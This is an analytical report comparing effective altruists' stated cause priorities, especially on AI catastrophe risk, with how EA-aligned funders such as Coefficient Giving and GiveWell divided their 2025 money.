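# Do fears of AI catastrophe drive effective altruist giving? Stated priorities compared with where the money goes

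## What is being asked, and who gives the money?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. It took shape about fifteen years ago, and its standard example of a good donation is still an insecticide-treated net that protects a child in sub-Saharan Africa from malaria. Many supporters also work on AI risk, the danger of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence, or fund people who do. How much fear of such a catastrophe explains the movement's giving has become a political dispute.

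In September 2026, after prominent people in the AI industry had called for slower development, the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported the post and an accusation by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that groups with ties to EA make up a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Critics on the left draw a similar picture from grant records. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (Jacob Davis, 2026) found that nearly $490 million of the roughly $840 million granted in 2025 by Coefficient Giving, the largest EA-aligned funder, went to long-term and existential risk, most of it to AI safety.

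Defenders of effective altruism also point to where the money goes. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit that supports the movement without directing it, conceded that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis. But he said that for many years "global health and development gets much more money than AI". He and Davis can both be right, because Davis counts only one of the funders and Robinson includes all of them. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a memo for the pledge organisation Giving What We Can, Moore (2026) estimated that about half of the whole network's 2025 money went to global health and about 30% to catastrophic risks of every kind.

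### The movement, its neighbours and its causes

EA has no membership list. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 for people willing to pledge at least a tenth of their income, and the Centre for Effective Altruism followed in 2012. But *Frequent questions & honest objections*, on the movement's website, states that nobody is in charge and that some people act on the ideas without calling themselves effective altruists. In practice, then, an "effective altruist" is someone who accepts the label.

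The rationalists are a separate community that overlaps heavily with EA. They gathered around LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and related blogs, and are interested in how to form true beliefs and act well on them. They were worried about AI before most people had thought about it. Supporters as well as critics sometimes blur the two groups. Scott Alexander, listing EA's achievements in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, admitted to "slightly conflating EA, rationalism, and AI doomerism".

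An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Funders usually budget for the wider category of global catastrophic risk (GCR), which includes AI risk, pandemics and nuclear war. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe but almost certainly not an existential one. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-term future matter most, or matter greatly, in deciding what to do. It gives one reason to care about extinction, but people don't have to be longtermists to care about it, because a disaster that killed everyone now alive would be bad enough to justify concern on any ordinary view.

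A cause area is a broad problem that funders budget for. The main ones in effective altruism (EA) are global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks (GCR). Smaller sums go to climate change and other causes. People who argue about whether EA is "really" about malaria or AI tend to overlook animal welfare, and they often count the whole GCR budget as AI money.

### Who gives

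About half of the money passes through a single organisation, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025. (Davis's total, from a public database of grants, is lower.) Of Berger's total, just over $200 million came from outside donors and the rest from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving says that for most of its history it worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". The largest block of EA money therefore depends on the beliefs of one couple and their advisers, which surveys of the movement's ordinary members cannot reveal.

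GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends cost-effective programmes in global health and development, raised $616 million from more than 35,000 donors, according to its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026). Individuals and family foundations gave 84% of this, and Coefficient Giving gave 16%. About 95% of the money isn't restricted to one charity, so GiveWell chooses which programmes to fund. It chooses only within global health and development, so a donor's opinion about AI can affect whether they give to GiveWell, but not how GiveWell uses the money.

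The sums drop quickly below these two. Moore credits Founders Pledge, which takes pledges from entrepreneurs, with moving about $180 million in 2025. A handful of others moved around $30 million each, among them Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the German-language fundraiser Effektiv Spenden. Some of the small funds specialise in AI or pandemics. Moore also notes that Founders Pledge is the only charity evaluator that covers AI risk. Somebody with $500 and a worry about AI therefore mostly has to trust a fund manager, without the kind of public, well-researched list of recommendations available to donors worried about malaria.

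About 86,000 individuals also gave in 2025, by Moore's rough count, which may count a person twice if they gave through two organisations. Their giving is very uneven, so the typical donor is unlike the people who give most of the money. Arjmand and Hassenfeld (2022), in *Outreach Update for Board*, a paper for GiveWell's directors, broke down the $210 million that donors other than Open Philanthropy gave through GiveWell in 2021. Those who gave at least $1 million supplied $117 million of it, and $53 million came from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin.

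The mix of donors may soon change. Moore expects a "third wave" of donors with new wealth, some of it from AI companies, and mentions that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took the 10% pledge as a student. But Moore is very uncertain whether the money will appear and whether its owners will give it according to EA principles.

### Why "where EA money goes" has no single answer

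Many of GiveWell's donors would not consider themselves effective altruists. GiveWell was founded in 2007, before the movement had its name, and by June 2011 it was publishing a profile of its typical "customer" (GiveWell 2011). Since then, more than 160,000 people have given to it or to its recommended programmes, according to its running tally (GiveWell 2019). Arjmand and Hassenfeld report that some donors say they found GiveWell through MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* or a rationalist blog, which is close to arriving through EA, while others came through a web search, a podcast, the *New York Times* or a personal-finance site. Nobody has published what share of donors came by each route. Counting all of them as effective altruists strongly supports the defenders' claim that the movement mainly funds causes such as bed nets, but much of that evidence disappears if only self-described effective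 altruists count.

Double counting is a smaller problem and can be fixed. Coefficient Giving funds programmes that GiveWell recommends, so adding the two organisations' totals counts $100 million twice for 2025. GiveWell also has three defensible figures for that year: $616 million raised, $427 million directed to programmes, and the roughly $490 million in Moore's memo, which excludes Coefficient Giving's contribution.

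Governments also pay for much of the work that EA funders support. When the United States cut foreign aid in 2025, GiveWell approved 25 grants, worth $53 million, to meet urgent needs the cuts had created, and it reports that the cuts affected most of the programmes it funds in some way. Private donors contribute too. Coefficient Giving (2025) brought together twelve philanthropic partners, who committed over $125 million to fight lead poisoning. These outside contributions are not EA money in the sense that matters to this dispute, though they go to causes, and sometimes to charities, that EA funders chose.

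The count leaves out some AI money. Moore had no 2025 figures for Macroscopic Ventures or the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but thinks the latter probably still distributes more than $10 million a year. Donation figures also exclude labour. Many effective altruists have taken jobs in AI safety, often at AI companies, and if a researcher gives up a better salary to do so, the lost income isn't counted as a donation.

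### Probability, priority and payment

A person can assign a high probability to AI catastrophe, rank AI risk as a top priority, or give money to reduce it without doing the other two, but discussions of "AI doomers" lump all three together.

The most common position by far is to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe but give no money to prevent it. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The whole EA network has perhaps 86,000 donors worldwide, so hardly any of those Americans can be giving through it to reduce that risk.

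Conversely, it is common inside the movement to prioritize AI risk without assigning catastrophe a high probability. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, describes those who put the chance of extinction from AI above 50% as a loud wing that doesn't represent most people in AI safety. Her impression comes from her own circles and many conversations rather than a survey, but it is coherent to prioritize a risk without thinking it probable. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose essay about a drowning child helped inspire EA, holds a similar position. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, denies being an "AI doomer" but praises people who took up AI safety before it was fashionable.

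The position is coherent in terms of expected value, which weighs the size of a harm by its likelihood. Suppose a donor has $100 million, counts only the eight billion or so people now alive, and thinks the money would lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. In expectation, that saves 80,000 people at $1,250 each. Some of the charities GiveWell recommends save a life for a few thousand dollars, so AI work comes out ahead. If the reduction is only one in a million, the cost rises to $12,500 a life, and bed nets are the better buy. These numbers are invented, but the real calculation has the same structure. The donor's overall probability of doom only sets an upper limit, since nobody can remove more risk than there is. The answer depends on how much difference the money makes, which no controlled trial can measure. Two donors who agree that the chance of catastrophe is 10% may therefore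 reasonably fund different things, because they disagree about how much their money would reduce it.

Stated priorities and giving can also differ for a related reason. Coefficient Giving chooses causes by importance, neglectedness (how little money they already attract) and tractability (how much extra money can achieve), so a cause can be overwhelmingly important but do badly on the other two. Davis argues that this is now true of AI safety, because it has no robust technical road map and Anthropic has just gone public at around $1.5 trillion. The second point is weaker than it looks, because an AI company's market value is not a budget for preventing catastrophe. Still, a reader could accept Davis's whole argument and give money to fight malaria while believing that AI is the gravest danger.

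Donors can also fund AI safety without much fear of extinction. Olvera says her acquaintances in AI safety are working on cybersecurity, computer chips and export controls, among other things, and a donor might fund any of these out of concern about war or crime. So a grant labelled "AI safety" is, on its own, poor evidence of what the donor expects to happen.

### Three tests of "drive"

The claim that fear of AI drives effective altruist giving is a causal one, and a large AI budget doesn't establish it. The claim could fail any of three tests.

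*Do shares of money match stated priorities?* If worry about AI drives giving, a community that ranks AI risk near the top should give a correspondingly large share of its money to reducing it. A causal link would be less likely if AI ranked high in surveys year after year but received a small share of the money, or if it received the largest share in a community that ranked it low. The test is crude. A survey counts a student and a billionaire equally, whereas donation totals weight them by wealth. A funder that cares about neglectedness also has no reason to match its shares to its rankings, so a mismatch may reflect only a shortage of good grants.

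*Do the more worried give more to AI work?* Answering this means comparing the share of each person's donations that goes to AI work, not the amount, since a rich sceptic may give more to everything. If worried and unconcerned people gave the same share, that would be evidence against a link, but not conclusive, because the most worried may have changed jobs instead of donating. If worried people gave a larger share, worry might still not be the cause, since someone who joins an AI safety group may pick up both the worry and the habit of donating from the same friends.

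*Does giving change when beliefs change?* This question comes closest to testing causation. It would count against a link if donors grew much more worried without changing their giving, or if the large shifts in giving turned out to have other causes. Such causes exist. Moore's figures show that GiveWell's income from donors other than Coefficient Giving roughly doubled in 2025, the year of the aid cuts, although Moore is unsure how much the cuts contributed. GiveWell reported that Coefficient Giving's reasons for renewing its support for GiveWell's recommendations included a larger Good Ventures fortune and a new estimate of cost-effectiveness, neither of which is a belief about AI.

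Timing makes this last test hard to run. In October 2023 Coefficient Giving promised $300 million to GiveWell's recommended programmes over three years, so a change of mind about AI in 2024 might not have affected that money until 2026. New commitments are therefore a better guide to a funder's current priorities than payments are. Giving can also cause fears about AI. Coefficient Giving says it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety from 2015, and a funder that pays for research and advocacy about a danger may well cause some of the worry that surveys later record.

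## How high do effective altruists and rationalists rank AI risk?

Effective altruists rank AI risk about level with global health, at the top of their list. In the 2024 EA Survey, about 70% of respondents rated each as a top or near-top priority, while 35% called AI risk the top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that runs the survey, has not published ratings of causes from any later edition. Its February 2026 summary, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, uses the same 2024 answers. The ratings therefore predate the AI advances of 2025 and 2026, which may well have increased concern about AI risk.

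About 1,850 people rated the causes on a five-point scale. On average, they rated both AI risk and global health just below the fourth point, "near-top priority". The fifth point is "top priority". The first three, from lowest to highest, mean that a cause should get no resources, some resources without being a priority, or significant resources but less than the top causes.

Biosecurity, which mainly means preventing pandemics, was close behind, with 47% of respondents calling it a near-top priority but only 15% calling it the top one. More respondents (21%) called animal welfare the top priority, but about 45% placed it no higher than the middle of the scale. Only 19% put mental health in the top two categories. Even so, Rethink Priorities found that at least half of respondents wanted every cause on the list to get significant resources.

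A respondent can rate several causes highly, so the 35% who called AI the top priority don't necessarily care only about AI. Elsey and Moss, in *EA Survey*, sorted respondents to the previous survey, from 2022, by which causes they rated highest. They classed AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other long-run concerns as "longtermist", and global poverty and mental health as "neartermist". They found that 26% gave their highest rating to causes of both kinds, 38% only to a longtermist cause and 21% only to a neartermist one.

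They also calculated how often one cause would beat another in a head-to-head choice. For each respondent, cause A scores 1 if it has the higher rating, 0 if it has the lower one and 0.5 for a tie, and the average across respondents is the chance that A wins. AI risk, global poverty and biosecurity all scored close to 0.5 against one another, so respondents to the 2022 EA Survey were about as likely to rate AI risk above global poverty as below it.

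### What share would they give to AI?

Rating a cause highly costs nothing, whereas dividing a fixed total forces people to take from one cause to give to another. The 2024 respondents also did this. On average they gave about 37% of the movement's resources to near-term causes that help humans, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to near-term causes that help animals. (They also gave about 10% to other causes; the published averages add up to slightly more than 100%.)

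The longtermist figure covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, since the full label was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". A smaller survey gave AI its own category. About 600 people answered it between December 2023 and January 2024 as a supplement to the EA Survey. Elsey and Moss report the average division as 29.7% for global health and development, 23.2% for AI risk, 18.7% for farmed animals, 16.0% for existential risks other than AI, 5.1% for wild animals and 7.3% for everything else.

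These people thus wanted about three-fifths of their existential-risk spending to go to AI. If the 2024 respondents would have split their 35% the same way, they wanted about 21% for AI. This is a rough calculation from two different samples, but both suggest a share between a fifth and a quarter. That is the share to compare with spending records when testing whether money matches stated priorities. It is large for one cause, but much smaller than one would expect if the movement were really about AI.

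Respondents disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. Elsey and Moss estimate that about half would give their largest or joint-largest share to global health, and that 37% would do so for AI. But for every cause except wild animals, they expect at most about one respondent in ten to allocate nothing.

"Resources" also include people's time. Someone who thinks AI safety is short of researchers and bed net programs are short of money could allocate 25% of resources to AI and be content if it received half that share of donations. Elsey and Moss add that respondents may have been describing an ideal, ignoring practical problems such as how fast funding can move.

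### The engagement gap

The people most involved in EA care more about AI than the least involved do. The EA Survey counts people as highly engaged if they describe their own engagement as "considerable" or "high", and the description of the highest level mentions helping to lead a local group or working at an EA-aligned organisation. In 2024 the highly engaged wanted more resources to go to longtermist causes than to near-term human ones, while the less engaged wanted the reverse. Leaders, whom Rethink Priorities surveyed separately, favoured longtermist causes even more strongly than the highly engaged did.

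| Group, 2024 | Longtermist causes, including GCR | Near-term human causes |
|---|---|---|
| Less engaged respondents | 29.7% | 45.8% |
| All respondents | about 35% | about 37% |
| Highly engaged respondents | 38.9% | 29.6% |
| Leaders (25 people) | 45.2% | 22.6% |

After Rethink Priorities controlled for age, gender, ethnicity, student status and time in the movement, engagement was substantially linked to how people divided resources, but the other factors were not.

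Survey averages give extra weight to highly engaged effective altruists, who are more likely to fill in a long survey about the movement. They made up about 55% of respondents in 2022, and the 2024 averages imply a similar proportion. Nobody knows their true share of the wider movement. If it is a quarter, reweighting the 2024 answers lowers the desired longtermist share from 35% to 32% and raises the share for near-term human causes from 37% to about 42%. Near-term human causes then lead by more, but the overall picture doesn't change much. It would change more if the movement included the many GiveWell donors who have never thought of themselves as effective altruists, since few of them are likely to take the survey.

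The gap is harder to explain. One possible reason is that people come in through global health and are gradually persuaded about AI. There is good evidence that this happens. In the 2019 survey, Rethink Priorities found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty (nearly a quarter of all respondents), and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks.

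Alternatively, people who are unconvinced about AI may drift away, leaving a more worried core without anyone changing their mind. There is evidence for this too. In 2019, people whose interest in EA had fallen over the previous year gave differing cause preferences as their second most common reason. In later research on dissatisfaction with the movement, 16% of the dissatisfied complained of too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. Both processes probably occur, but they have different implications for giving. A donor who is persuaded may move money from malaria nets to AI, while one who drifts away may keep buying nets but stop answering surveys.

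One survey of active members conflicts with these results. Its roughly 250 respondents, who spent more than five hours a week on an EA cause, considered global health and animal welfare more promising than AI risk. About 45% disagreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, and about 25% agreed. But comparable people in the 2022 EA Survey put AI and biosecurity first. This was true of both the more than 500 employees of EA organisations and the more than 800 people doing direct work on a cause.

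The larger samples deserve more weight on the ranking, partly because "promising" is ambiguous. A person might call a small, undeveloped field promising and still want most of the money to go elsewhere. The smaller survey also had participants guess how the others would answer, which the EA Survey had not done. They expected much more enthusiasm for longtermism than the others reported, so people in the movement, like outsiders, overestimate how far it has moved in that direction.

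### What leaders want

The 25 leaders in the table attended the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who run or fund organisations that build the EA movement. Rethink Priorities surveyed them with the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. In a separate question about money alone, the leaders allocated 26.8% to AI safety, 15.7% to global health, 14.7% to farmed animals, 10.2% to building EA and related communities, and 8.2% to biosecurity. Their share for AI safety was only slightly higher than the share ordinary members had allocated a year earlier. The two groups differed much more on global health, where the leaders allocated about half of the members' 29.7%.

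With so few people, small differences aren't meaningful. Individual answers for AI ranged from about 5% to about 45%. The organisers had also chosen attendees with particular attention to decisions about funding and the EA brand, and gave them 30 minutes to answer a long list of difficult questions.

Rethink Priorities found that leaders' desired share for AI was similar in 2024 to what it had been at the 2019 Leaders' Forum, an earlier gathering of the same kind. The desired share for global health rose from 10.9% to 16.2% on a comparable basis, and the share for farmed animals rose from 9.5% to 15.2%. These changes may reflect differences in who attended. Some leaders surely became more afraid of AI between 2019 and 2024, but even if leaders in general did, the group didn't want a noticeably larger share of the budget for it.

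The leaders also leaned slightly against promoting AI safety more than other EA ideas, and agreement was lower than in 2023. They strongly agreed that AI safety should bring in many more people who are not effective altruists. Someone very worried about AI could hold both views if they think the field will do better when it isn't an EA project.

### How the ratings have changed since 2015

In the 2015 EA Survey, global health and poverty was rated far above every other cause. Its average rating then fell as those for AI risk and animal welfare rose. AI risk had almost caught up with global health and poverty by 2022 and was level with it in 2024. Only the ratings for AI risk and animal welfare rose between 2022 and 2024, while climate change and mental health fell to the lowest averages on record.

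Some of this trend must reflect people growing more afraid of AI, but each survey reaches a different group of people, and the groups have shrunk. About 3,000 people rated the causes in 2022, over a thousand more than in 2024. If those who dropped out cared less about AI than those who stayed, the average would have risen even if nobody changed their rating. The 2019 answers about switching causes are therefore better evidence of changed minds than the nine-year trend, although they rely on people correctly remembering what they used to think.

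For the same reason, a rise in the average rating doesn't by itself show the "change in belief" needed for the third test of drive. That test would require data on the same people's ratings and donations over several years.

### How likely do rationalists think a catastrophe is?

Surveys usually ask rationalists about probabilities and effective altruists about priorities. LessWrong's 2023 survey asked its 558 respondents how likely humanity is to reach 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people. The median answer was 65%, which implies a 35% chance of such a catastrophe, and the mean was 58%. A quarter of respondents gave humanity a 30% chance or less of avoiding one, and another quarter gave it 80% or more.

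These numbers are alarming, but they don't measure fear of AI, since the catastrophe could be a war or an engineered pandemic. The question is also easy to read backwards. A respondent to the next year's survey asked for a version without the negatives, and anyone who sees only the label "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)" beside "65" may wrongly conclude that the typical LessWrong user expects a catastrophe.

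Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, got more specific estimates by asking people who work on long-term risks from AI about two ways the future could lose most of its value. The median estimate was 20% for the risk from too little technical safety research and 30% for the risk from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Only 44 people replied, about 38% of those he approached, and he warned that their views may have affected whether they replied.

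A newer poll gives similar figures. In February 2026, 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. These figures combine two outcomes, so they are not estimates of the chance that everyone dies. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment much more likely.

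The same people then said whether they would put more or fewer resources into each area, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Work against a takeover by misaligned AI, the classic rationalist fear, averaged −0.14, while work against people using AI to seize power averaged +0.78. They could still have been worried about misaligned AI, because the question was about changes to current effort, and several of them favoured whatever they thought most neglected. Attendees who wrote memos for the meeting broadly agreed that a shortage of talent, not of funding, was holding the field back. Someone can therefore think the danger is very high without particularly wanting more donations to address it.

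Both polls surveyed people who had already chosen to work on these risks, so they can't show what ordinary rationalists think, let alone ordinary effective altruists. The LessWrong survey isn't a substitute for the EA Survey either. In 2023, 28% of LessWrong respondents considered themselves members of the EA movement, 35% chose "sorta" and 37% said no.

The rationalist surveys contain very little information about giving. The 298 LessWrong respondents who reported their donations for the past year gave an average of about $10,700. The median was $100, so a few very large donors account for nearly all of that average. The published results do not show which causes received the money. LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of its polls, includes analyses of members' charitable giving from 2015 and 2016, but these are too old to show much about how people have reacted to modern AI.

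Reader surveys by Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, have far more respondents. But *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024), with 5,981 respondents, and *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), with 5,975, contain no figures for AI risk or giving. About 5,500 people in each year let Alexander publish their answers, so anybody can look for relevant questions in the data. For now there is no rationalist ranking of causes to compare with the EA one, and no published figure that links rationalists' estimates of the probability of doom to what they give.

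### Does worry about AI depend on longtermism?

The surveys only partly support the view, common among critics, that fear of AI is a product of longtermism and that people fund AI safety for the sake of trillions who might live in the distant future. Elsey and Moss found that 46% of respondents in 2022 agreed that, for anyone trying to do good, effects on the far future matter more than anything else, while 37% disagreed. In the 2020 survey, 68.5% agreed with an earlier longtermist statement, but the two results can't be read as a trend because the 2022 question was new.

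Average agreement with the 2022 statement then fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, while the rating for AI rose. About 70% of respondents in 2024 rated AI a top or near-top priority. If agreement with the statement was still close to 46%, then at least about 24% of respondents gave AI that rating without endorsing the statement. The real number is probably higher, since some of those who endorsed it will have rated AI lower. Some of this group may accept a milder longtermism, in which the far future matters greatly but not most, and the rest presumably have other reasons for prioritizing AI.

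The two views are nevertheless strongly linked. In 2024, people who agreed with the longtermist statement tended to rate AI higher. People who rated AI highly also gave the longtermist category almost twice as large a share of resources. The second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because that category explicitly covered global catastrophic risks. A respondent who feared being killed by AI in 2035 but did not care about the distant future would still have put resources there.

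People who rate AI risk highly also tend to be comfortable with long shots that would matter a great deal if they succeeded, willing to accept a high chance of achieving nothing, and reluctant to defer to mainstream experts. Ratings for biosecurity and nuclear security had no strong link to any of these attitudes, or to longtermism. Yet a bad enough pandemic could also end humanity's long-term future, so if concern for future generations alone explained the high ratings for AI risk, it should raise the ratings for biosecurity too. People who prioritize AI risk seem to differ from others at least partly in their attitude to uncertain evidence.

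Concern about AI catastrophe also depends less on longtermism if people expect advanced AI within their own lifetime. The median LessWrong respondent in 2023 expected AI to do the intellectual work of human experts by 2030. The median attendee at the 2026 summit saw an even chance that by 2033 AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

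## How is the money divided among causes?

About half of the roughly $2 billion that EA organisations moved in 2025 went to global health, and about 30% to global catastrophic risks (GCR). About 10% went to animal welfare and about 5% to climate change, according to Moore's memo for Giving What We Can, the most complete count available. The other 5% or so was hard to classify.

These shares combine three pools of money that are divided differently among causes. Coefficient Giving moved about $1 billion, and Moore estimates that half of it went to GCR, 35% to global health and 10% to animal welfare. GiveWell moved about $490 million from donors other than Coefficient, all of it to global health. The rest of the network, some 70 mostly small organisations, also moved about $490 million, of which roughly 40% went to global health, 20% to GCR, 20% to climate change and 10% to animals. Multiplying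 each pool's shares by its total gives the amounts below, rounded to the nearest $10 million.

| 2025, $ million | Coefficient Giving | GiveWell | All others | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 350 | 490 | 200 | 1,040 | 52% |
| GCR | 500 | 0 | 100 | 600 | 30% |
| Animal welfare | 100 | 0 | 50 | 150 | 8% |
| Climate change | – | 0 | 100 | 100 | 5% |
| Other or unclear | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 5% |

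Coefficient supplied about $500 million of the $600 million for global catastrophic risks (GCR). Without it, the network would have given about 70% of its money to global health and only 10% to GCR. The animal share is about 7.5%, a little below Moore's rounded figure of 10%. Outside the two largest organisations, climate change attracts as much money as AI, pandemics and nuclear war combined, although respondents to the EA Survey rate it near the bottom.

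Moore doesn't separate AI from the other catastrophic risks, so AI's share has to be estimated from other figures. Berger reports that Coefficient gave $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025, which alone is about 8% of the network's money. Davis counted nearly $490 million in Coefficient's grants, and if he is right that most of it went to AI safety, AI's share is above 12%. It can't be much above 30%, which is the share for all catastrophic risks together.

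### How good is the estimate?

Moore relied mainly on an annual survey in which organisations report their own figures, and on a spreadsheet that Giving What We Can doesn't publish. Moore then took what the memo calls "a rough look" at the causes, with help from the AI model Claude, and rounded most shares to the nearest 5% or 10%. Outsiders can check the arithmetic but not how Moore sorted the money by cause.

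The memo covers only money with a "high-impact destination", meaning one that an impact-focused evaluator recommends or funds. This limit matters most for Founders Pledge. It moved about $300 million in 2025, but Moore counts only about $180 million of that. Founders Pledge reports $196 million for its high-impact recommendations. Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, received about $50 million from one anonymous donor but reported only about $30 million in total, because it may spread the grants over two years.

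Moore's figures omit some AI funders, but including them would change the split only slightly. Commenting on the previous year's memo, a representative of Macroscopic Ventures expected the organization to give between $30 million and $40 million in 2025. Adding $40 million for Macroscopic and $10 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and assigning all of it to GCR, would raise the GCR share from 30% to about 32%.

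An error in Coefficient's split would matter more. Berger's total exceeds Davis's by at least $160 million. If all the money missing from Davis's count went to GCR, Coefficient's GCR share would be about 65%, and the whole network's would be about 38%. If none of it did, Coefficient's share would be about 49%, close to Moore's figure. So Moore's 30% for the whole network could be several percentage points too low, unless Davis's category is broader than Moore's.

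The categories changed between the 2025 and 2026 memos. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025) classed about 10% of the network's 2024 money as going to "meta charities", which work one step removed from direct impact, for example by raising money for other charities. About 20% of Coefficient's money went to them. The 2026 memo has no such category, and Moore doesn't explain where that money went. A programme that trains AI safety researchers could count as either meta or GCR, so some of the 2025 money for GCR might have counted as meta a year earlier.

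An earlier estimate, Benjamin Todd's *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (80,000 Hours, 2021), found that in 2019 about 44% of funding went to global health, 13% to farm animals, 10% to biosecurity, 10% to AI and 8% to near-term US policy. Todd called the figures "extremely rough". He also found that AI, animal welfare, and research and other work that supports the movement as a whole received a larger share of people's working time than of funding.

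### True numbers for both sides

Critics and defenders can each cite an accurate figure, depending on which funders they count. Across the whole network, global health received about 1.7 times as much as global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI along with other risks.

A defender can get a more striking number by excluding Coefficient, which puts global health at 70% and GCR at 10%. But that leaves out half the money and the funder that most of the argument is about. A critic can instead exclude GiveWell, arguing that many of its donors have never considered themselves effective altruists. GCR then leads narrowly, with about 40% to global health's 37%.

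Leaving out GiveWell is easier to justify, but some of its donors are committed effective altruists, so excluding all of its money goes too far. On Moore's figures, global health falls behind GCR only if less than about $50 million of GiveWell's $490 million, roughly a tenth, comes from people who belong to the movement. Nobody has measured the real fraction, but a tenth seems low for an organisation that has been central to EA since it began. The defenders' ranking therefore probably holds under a strict definition of the movement, though global health's lead shrinks a great deal. If half of GiveWell's money counts, global health gets about 46% and GCR about 34%.

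If Coefficient and GiveWell are both left out, global health gets about 40% of the remaining money and GCR about 20%. Moore warns that these two organisations, the largest, may not reflect how the wider community's donors will give as the number of donors grows. The smaller organisations don't represent only ordinary members either, since the entrepreneurs of Founders Pledge account for more than a third of the smaller organisations' total.

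### Did members get the split they wanted?

The table below sets the division that respondents to the 2024 EA Survey wanted, as Rethink Priorities reported it, beside the 2025 money.

| | All respondents wanted | Highly engaged wanted | Actual, whole network | Actual, without GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes, including GCR | 35.0% | 38.9% | 30% | 40% |
| Near-term human causes (actual: global health) | 36.6% | 29.6% | 52% | 37% |
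| Near-term animal causes | 24.3% | 26.1% | 8% | 10% |
| Everything else | 10.0% | about 10% | 10% | 13% |

Across the whole network, GCR received about five percentage points less than respondents wanted, and about nine points less than highly engaged respondents wanted. The five-point gap is small enough to be a measurement artifact. The desired shares add up to about 106%, and scaling them down to 100% reduces that gap to about three points.

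Animal welfare fell much further short of its desired share. Respondents wanted it to get about a quarter of resources, which would have been about $480 million in 2025, but it received about $150 million. Global health received over $300 million more than its desired share. To match the split respondents wanted, funders would have had to move that extra money mostly to animal charities, with a smaller part going to catastrophic risks.

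If GiveWell is excluded, global health gets almost exactly the share that respondents wanted. Global catastrophic risks, which include AI, get about five percentage points more than respondents wanted and about one point more than highly engaged respondents wanted. Whether the movement underfunds or overfunds catastrophic risks therefore depends on whether GiveWell's donors belong to it. Animal welfare falls at least 14 points short with or without GiveWell.

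The survey answers suggested that respondents wanted between a fifth and a quarter of the money to go to AI. AI received that share in 2025 if it got about two-thirds to five-sixths of the GCR total. This is plausible, given how much of Coefficient's GCR money goes to AI, but Moore's figures aren't enough to confirm it.

Leaders wanted a split further from the actual one than ordinary members did. In the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, leaders wanted 23.8% of resources to go to animals, about as much as ordinary members did, but they wanted global health to get less than a third of the share of money it received in 2025. Coefficient puts a larger share into global catastrophic risks than even these leaders wanted, but gives animals less than half the share they wanted.

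On the first test of "drive", the money roughly matches the stated priority for catastrophic risks. This is weak evidence that stated priorities reliably determine spending, because animals, one of the community's main causes, receive only a third of the desired amount.

Elsey and Moss had already found this gap in *EA Survey* when they compared members' answers from 2023–24 with the 2019 spending estimates. Members wanted less money to go to global health than it had received, and more to go to animals and to AI and other existential risks.

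These comparisons are approximate, partly because the survey came a year before the spending and covered people's time as well as money. Their categories also differ. Coefficient pays for campaigns to build more housing in the United States, which help people now alive but aren't global health. Climate change could belong under near-term human causes or under "everything else". Some respondents who expect dangerous AI within a decade may have counted it as a near-term human cause, despite the survey's label.

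### Why other counts disagree

Compilers have removed the overlap between Coefficient's and GiveWell's grants in two ways. Rubens (2025), in *Historical EA funding data*, removed the shared grants from Coefficient's list. A 2022 compilation removed them from GiveWell's, apparently dropping whole grants even when Coefficient was only one of several contributors.

If made correctly, the choice doesn't affect the network's overall split, but it does change each funder's split. Removing $100 million of GiveWell-recommended grants from Coefficient's $1 billion lowers its global health share from 35% to about 28% and raises its GCR share from 50% to about 56%. A reader could mistake this for a change in Coefficient's priorities.

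National fundraisers create a smaller overlap when they send their donors' money through GiveWell or a similar organisation, as many do. GiveWell raised about $110 million for grants from Coefficient and other effective giving organisations combined. Coefficient committed $100 million of that, so the others can have contributed only about $10 million, or half a percent of the network's total. GiveWell also occasionally gives money to Coefficient, including $1.85 million in 2025 for follow-up studies of education programmes.

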